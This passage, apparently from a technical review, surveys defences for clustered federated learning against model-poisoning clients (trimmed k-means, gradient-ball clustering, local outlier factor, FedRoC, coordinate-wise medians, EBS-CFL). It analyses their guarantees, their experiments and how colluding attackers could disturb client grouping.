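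A second test used web-search data and made 30% of clients malicious by adding random vectors to their otherwise ordinary models. The estimation error was 0.125 with trimmed k-means and a trimmed mean, and 0.256 without either. Ghosh and colleagues constructed the true groups by linking similar queries, then removed the small groups, which left four large ones. The test therefore did not cover clients with rare data. Neither test included attackers who chose their models to change which clients were grouped together.

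### Clustering around each client's own gradient

Werner, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Personalized and Robust Federated Learning*, drop the idea of a fixed partition. Every client has its own model and sends it to all the others in each round. They compute their gradients at that model and send them back. The client then looks for gradients similar to its own, starting from its own gradient as the centre $v$ and repeating the update

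$$v \leftarrow \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i, \qquad y_i = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } \|z_i - v\| \le \tau \\ v & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $z_i$ is the gradient from client $i$, $N$ the number of clients and $\tau$ a radius. Gradients outside the ball have no effect, and the client uses the final $v$ to update its model.

This limits what attackers can do, as a short calculation shows. Suppose the client's group has $n$ honest members whose gradients are all 0, and no other honest gradients are in the ball. When the centre stops moving, the pulls on it cancel. The honest members pull it back with total strength $n\|v\|$, and each of $f$ attackers can pull with strength at most $\tau$, so

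$$\|v\| \le \frac{f}{n}\,\tau$$

Ten attackers against 40 honest members can move the centre by at most a quarter of the radius. There is also no merging step in which a few false uploads could connect two groups. But if there are as many attackers as honest members, the centre can move far enough to leave the honest gradients outside the ball.

The proof makes four main assumptions.

- Clients in the same cluster share their stationary points, and their gradients differ from the cluster's average by at most a fixed multiple of that average's length.
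- Clients in different clusters have no common optimum, and their gradients stay apart near their own optima.
- The noise in each client's gradient is independent and has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.
- The loss functions are smooth, so gradients cannot change abruptly. They don't have to be convex, which makes the theory more relevant to neural networks than the guarantees for IFCA.

For the simpler case in which a cluster's members send independent samples from one distribution, the expected squared error of the estimated centre is at most of the order

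$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma^3}{\Delta} + \beta\sigma\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the distance between clusters and $\beta$ is the malicious share of all clients. The first term is ordinary sampling error, the second is the added error from not knowing the groups, and the third comes from attackers at the edge of the ball. Rare clients get the weakest protection here too, because both conditions of the guarantee depend on the cluster's share of the clients. $\beta$ can be at most a small constant times that share, and the required distance between clusters is inversely proportional to it, so a cluster with 1% of the clients has to be 25 times as far from the others as one with 25%.

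The proof covers attackers who know the method and place their gradients as harmfully as possible, but the experiments used less demanding attacks. Werner and colleagues created four clusters of 50 honest clients on MNIST, each with its own labelling, and added 50 malicious clients to each. The attackers sent either very large gradients or gradients with the opposite sign. The method still reached high accuracy, while a single global model deteriorated badly. This is encouraging because half of all clients were malicious, well beyond what the guarantee covers. However, very large gradients fall outside the ball, and nobody tested attackers who stay just inside it.

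The MNIST tests also set the radius so that the ball contained the nearest 20% of gradients. For a client whose group makes up 5% of the population, such a ball contains at least three outsiders for every member. Colluding attackers who know a client's gradient could submit gradients close to it, which would shrink the ball and leave honest members outside.

The main obstacle in practice is that a thousand clients would have to compute and exchange about a million gradients in every round. Each client would also see everyone else's model. In the MNIST tests, the clients were randomly divided into 16 subgroups in each round to reduce the work. Another version needs only one upload per client, because each client sends the server its momentum, a running average of its gradients. Averaging reduces the noise in honest clients' gradients, but the server cannot check that a malicious client has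 averaged its own.

### Outliers by local density

Ma, Xie and Long (2022), in *Personalized Federated Learning with Robust Clustering Against Model Poisoning*, combine clustered training with the local outlier factor, a standard measure that compares the density of points around a client's upload with the density around its nearest neighbours. A value near 1 is normal, and a much higher value marks an outlier.

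A local density measure is less likely to reject small groups than a rule that accepts only the largest one, but the result depends heavily on the number of neighbours it uses. If the five rare clients from the first example are about 100 times as far from the main group as its members are from their neighbours, using four neighbours gives each rare client a factor of about 1, because its neighbours are the other four. With five neighbours, the fifth has to come from the main group, and the factor jumps to about 21. The same holds for five colluding attackers.

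A density test would also increase the number of attackers needed to build a bridge. If the test requires each upload to have four close neighbours, a single false upload in the empty space between two groups fails, but five nearly identical ones pass because each has the other four as neighbours. A bridge with two positions would then take ten attackers instead of two.

Attackers can also make the test reject an honest client if they know roughly what it will upload. Suppose its fellow members are 1 away from it, and five attackers upload values 0.5 away from it, with gaps of about 0.01 between them. Its four nearest neighbours are now attackers, whose surroundings are about 50 times as dense as its own, so its factor is about 50. The server discards the honest client and keeps the attackers.

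Ma and colleagues state that the method has a breakdown point of at least 0.5. The breakdown point is the share of false inputs that an estimator can withstand before its error becomes unlimited. The groups can still be wrong when the share of false inputs is below that point. For example, suppose a server keeps the two largest groups, and the clients are 70 from one honest group, 10 from another and 20 colluding attackers. The 10 clients in the smaller honest group lose their cluster, even though only 20% of clients are malicious.

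### Choosing a typical random sample

The doctoral thesis *Multi-Center Federated Learning to Cluster Clients with non-IID data* (Xie, 2020) describes a different robust clustering method, FedRoC. In each round, the server draws many random blocks of clients and clusters each block separately. It calculates how far the members of each block are from their cluster centres, then uses the centres from the block with the median distance. A block distorted by attackers should have an unusually high or low distance, so the server should not select it.

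This works best if most blocks contain no attacker, which is difficult to arrange. A block needs more clients than there are clusters, so five clusters require blocks of at least six clients. If 10% of clients are malicious, 53% of six-client blocks contain no attacker, but if 25% are malicious, only 18% do. A group of honest clients that makes up 5% of the population is missing from 74% of six-client blocks, so the selected block will often exclude it. Larger blocks would include rare clients more often, but they would also be more likely to include attackers.

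The tests used 10% and 25% malicious clients, who multiplied their updates by a large factor. On three datasets, test accuracy fell by 3.0 to 11.2, presumably in percentage points, with the largest drop on CelebA (photographs of faces). Xie also measured how similar each cluster was to its nearest neighbour, where a lower value means more distinct clusters. With 25% malicious clients on FEMNIST, the value rose from 3.0 to 4.9 for a method without the robust step but stayed near 1.1 for FedRoC. This comes closer than accuracy to measuring the grouping under attack, but distinct clusters can still contain the wrong clients.

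The robust step also lowers accuracy when there is no attack, from 90.3% to 88.6% on FEMNIST and from 93.0% to 87.2% on CelebA. The thesis suggests that clients whose data fit no cluster should adapt a model locally, which would help honest outliers somewhat even if the clustering ignores them.

### False cluster reports

Ngoh and colleagues designed Coordinate-wise Median Clustered for systems in which malicious clients can misreport their cluster as well as falsify their updates. The server takes the median of each parameter separately within each cluster. Ngoh and colleagues prove that plain averaging within each cluster does not converge under attack, and that their method converges quickly to high accuracy.

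The median doesn't detect false reports. It protects a cluster only while most of its members are honest, as in the robust version of IFCA by Tao and colleagues.

A median also disadvantages clients whose data differ from the majority's. If three members of a cluster upload 0 and two honest members with different data upload 4, the median is 0, just as it would be if the two were attackers. This can happen without any attack in IFCA, because the number of models is fixed and clients with rare data may have to share a cluster with others.

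### Cosine weights and encrypted clusters

*EBS-CFL* adds FLTrust's cosine weighting to IFCA. At the start, the server trains one model per cluster on a small, clean public dataset and keeps the updates as references. Each client chooses its cluster as in IFCA. The server then weights and rescales the client's update as in FLTrust, using the reference for that cluster.

The server does this without seeing any client's update or cluster. A separate key centre gives each client secret matrices, which the client uses to encode its update and its choice of cluster together. The server runs two checks on the encoded upload.

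1. A verification key tests whether the client used the encoding correctly.
2. The squared length of the upload has to be 3, because a correct upload combines an update of length 1 with two random masks of length 1. This prevents a client from gaining influence with a longer update.

If a check fails, the server either asks the client to resend or restarts the process. A malicious client could presumably delay training by failing checks repeatedly, unless the server excludes it.

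The weighting does restrict attackers who gather in one cluster. An update at angle $\varphi$ to the reference gets a weight of $\cos\varphi$, so its push at right angles to the reference is $\cos\varphi\sin\varphi$, which peaks at one half when $\varphi$ is 45°. If 38 honest updates match the reference exactly and 20 attackers all push the same way at this angle, the combined update turns by only about 12°. Real updates match less well, and if each honest update had a cosine similarity of 0.1 to the reference, with no other common direction among them, the turn would be about 44°. Attackers need to know the reference to push this efficiently, and although the scheme keeps it secret, they might be able to estimate it from the public dataset.

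In the main experiments, 40% of clients were malicious and either flipped labels or used the Sine attack. Sine exploits cosine similarity by creating updates that resemble the central honest update but differ from the other clients' updates. The table gives the final accuracy in percent.

| Method | Flipped labels, very different data | Flipped labels, milder differences | Sine, very different data | Sine, milder differences |
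|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 38.8 | 41.8 | 12.8 | 43.6 |
| IFCA | 48.2 | 49.6 | 12.3 | 41.5 |
| FLTrust | 49.5 | 57.9 | 47.3 | 59.6 |
| EBS-CFL | 62.1 | 65.9 | 60.6 | 66.7 |

EBS-CFL had the highest accuracy in every column and lost less than 4% compared with a run without attackers. On CIFAR-100 with flipped labels and very different data across clients, it reached 23.1%, against 18.0% for IFCA and 5.7% for FLTrust. These are good results for such a high share of malicious clients. However, the strongest form of Sine assumes that the attackers know the server's reference, and the tests used a weaker form because EBS-CFL hides that reference. Further tests included an attack called "Adaptive", but all clients in those tests had the same data distribution, so there was no grouping to disturb.

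The clean data have to represent every cluster. If a rare group is missing from them, its honest updates may point away from all the references and get no weight. *EBS-CFL* mentions that the server is also likely to classify honest updates as poisoned if clients start from a different random model than the server did. The references are also fixed at the start, but honest updates change direction during training.

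Protecting privacy adds work for the server as well as the clients. The bound on the server's computation includes a term proportional to the cube of the number of clusters, but the amount of data each client sends does not depend on the number of clients. Encryption also hides cluster sizes, so the server could not detect attackers gathering in one cluster.

### None of the tests attacked the grouping

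The table compares what the studies claim to tolerate with what they tested.

| Defence | Malicious share tolerated | Attacks tested | Attack on membership, adapted to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage method (Ghosh and colleagues) | Less than half of each cluster, but only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ for trimmed k-means | Synthetic outliers, up to 30% malicious on real data | No |
| Gradient clustering (Werner and colleagues) | A small constant times the cluster's share of all clients | Very large or reversed gradients, 50% malicious | Covered by the proof, not tested |
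| Local density (Ma and colleagues) | Breakdown point of at least 0.5 | Model poisoning | The abstract names none |
| FedRoC (Xie) | No explicit limit | Lengthened updates, 10% and 25% malicious | No |
| Coordinate-wise Median Clustered (Ngoh and colleagues) | Less than half of each cluster, as for any median | False updates and false cluster reports | False reports only; the abstract names no adapted attack |
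| *EBS-CFL* | No explicit limit | Flipped labels and Sine, 40% malicious | No, Sine targets the weighting |

Several of these defences probably make the grouping harder to attack, but none has been shown to withstand Cluster-U-M or Cluster-U-D, the most relevant attacks. A limited search that included work from 2025 and 2026 found only Vo and colleagues' tests of FLTrust and FLAME against these attacks.

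### Clustering again

An operator can also take simpler precautions. We found no tests of them against attacks on the clustering step, so we can judge their value only from how the clustering methods work.

If the clustering is repeated, early errors need not be permanent. Such errors can occur even without an attacker. Werner and colleagues give an example with three clients in which clients 2 and 3 belong together, but client 3's gradient is so noisy that half the time it has the same sign as client 1's. When that happens, bipartitioning separates clients 2 and 3 and never compares them again.

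Repeating the clustering can still fail if the server compares gradients that the clients computed at different models. In another of their examples, clients 1 and 2 belong together, and the server groups them correctly in the first round. After one step, clients 2 and 3 both reach points where their gradients are zero, so the server groups them together, and client 2 never reaches its optimum. Having every client compute its gradient at the same model avoids this mistake but requires extra communication.

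Repetition also gives attackers more opportunities. If an attack has a 20% chance of disturbing any one clustering, one-time clustering carries a 20% chance that the groups are wrong for the whole of training. With ten separate clusterings, the chance that at least one is wrong rises to 89%, although the groups are still wrong for only 20% of training on average. Harm that lasts a tenth of training is usually easier to repair than permanent harm. Using the majority result of five clusterings would reduce the risk to about 6% if each attempt succeeds or fails by chance, independently of the others, but it would not help against an attack that succeeds every time.

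### Limits on length and cluster size

A limit on update length stops attacks that rely on a few huge uploads, but not attacks that use short bridge uploads. A minimum length would force bridge uploads to have more effect on the average, making them easier to notice, but honest updates also become short as training converges. PACFL's signatures are made of unit-length vectors, so a limit on length doesn't help there.

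A minimum cluster size stops a false split from leaving one honest client alone, but attackers can fill the remaining places in the cluster. With a minimum of five, four attackers can form a permitted cluster with one honest client and recover its exact update. The same rule denies an honest group of four its own model. A server would do less harm to rare clients if it inspected undersized clusters more closely instead of rejecting them automatically.

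### Returning to the joint model

The server could also undo a split that lowers accuracy, as Sattler and colleagues suggested. If it has no suitable test data, it has to rely on what clients report, and the result depends on how it averages those reports. Suppose a split gains 16 clients one percentage point each and loses four clients 20 points each. The mean change is −3.2 points, so the server undoes the split. If one more client, an attacker, reports a gain of 100 points, the mean rises to +1.7 and the server keeps the split. The median is less sensitive to a false report, but here it is +1 with or without the attacker, so the server would keep the split despite the four clients' losses.

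The remedy suggested earlier for misplaced newcomers, letting each client choose between the two models, avoids this problem because no other client's report can influence the choice. With 100 test images and an accuracy of about 90%, each measurement has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a client would probably notice a loss of 20 points but not a loss of 2. The remedy also works only if the joint model is sound.
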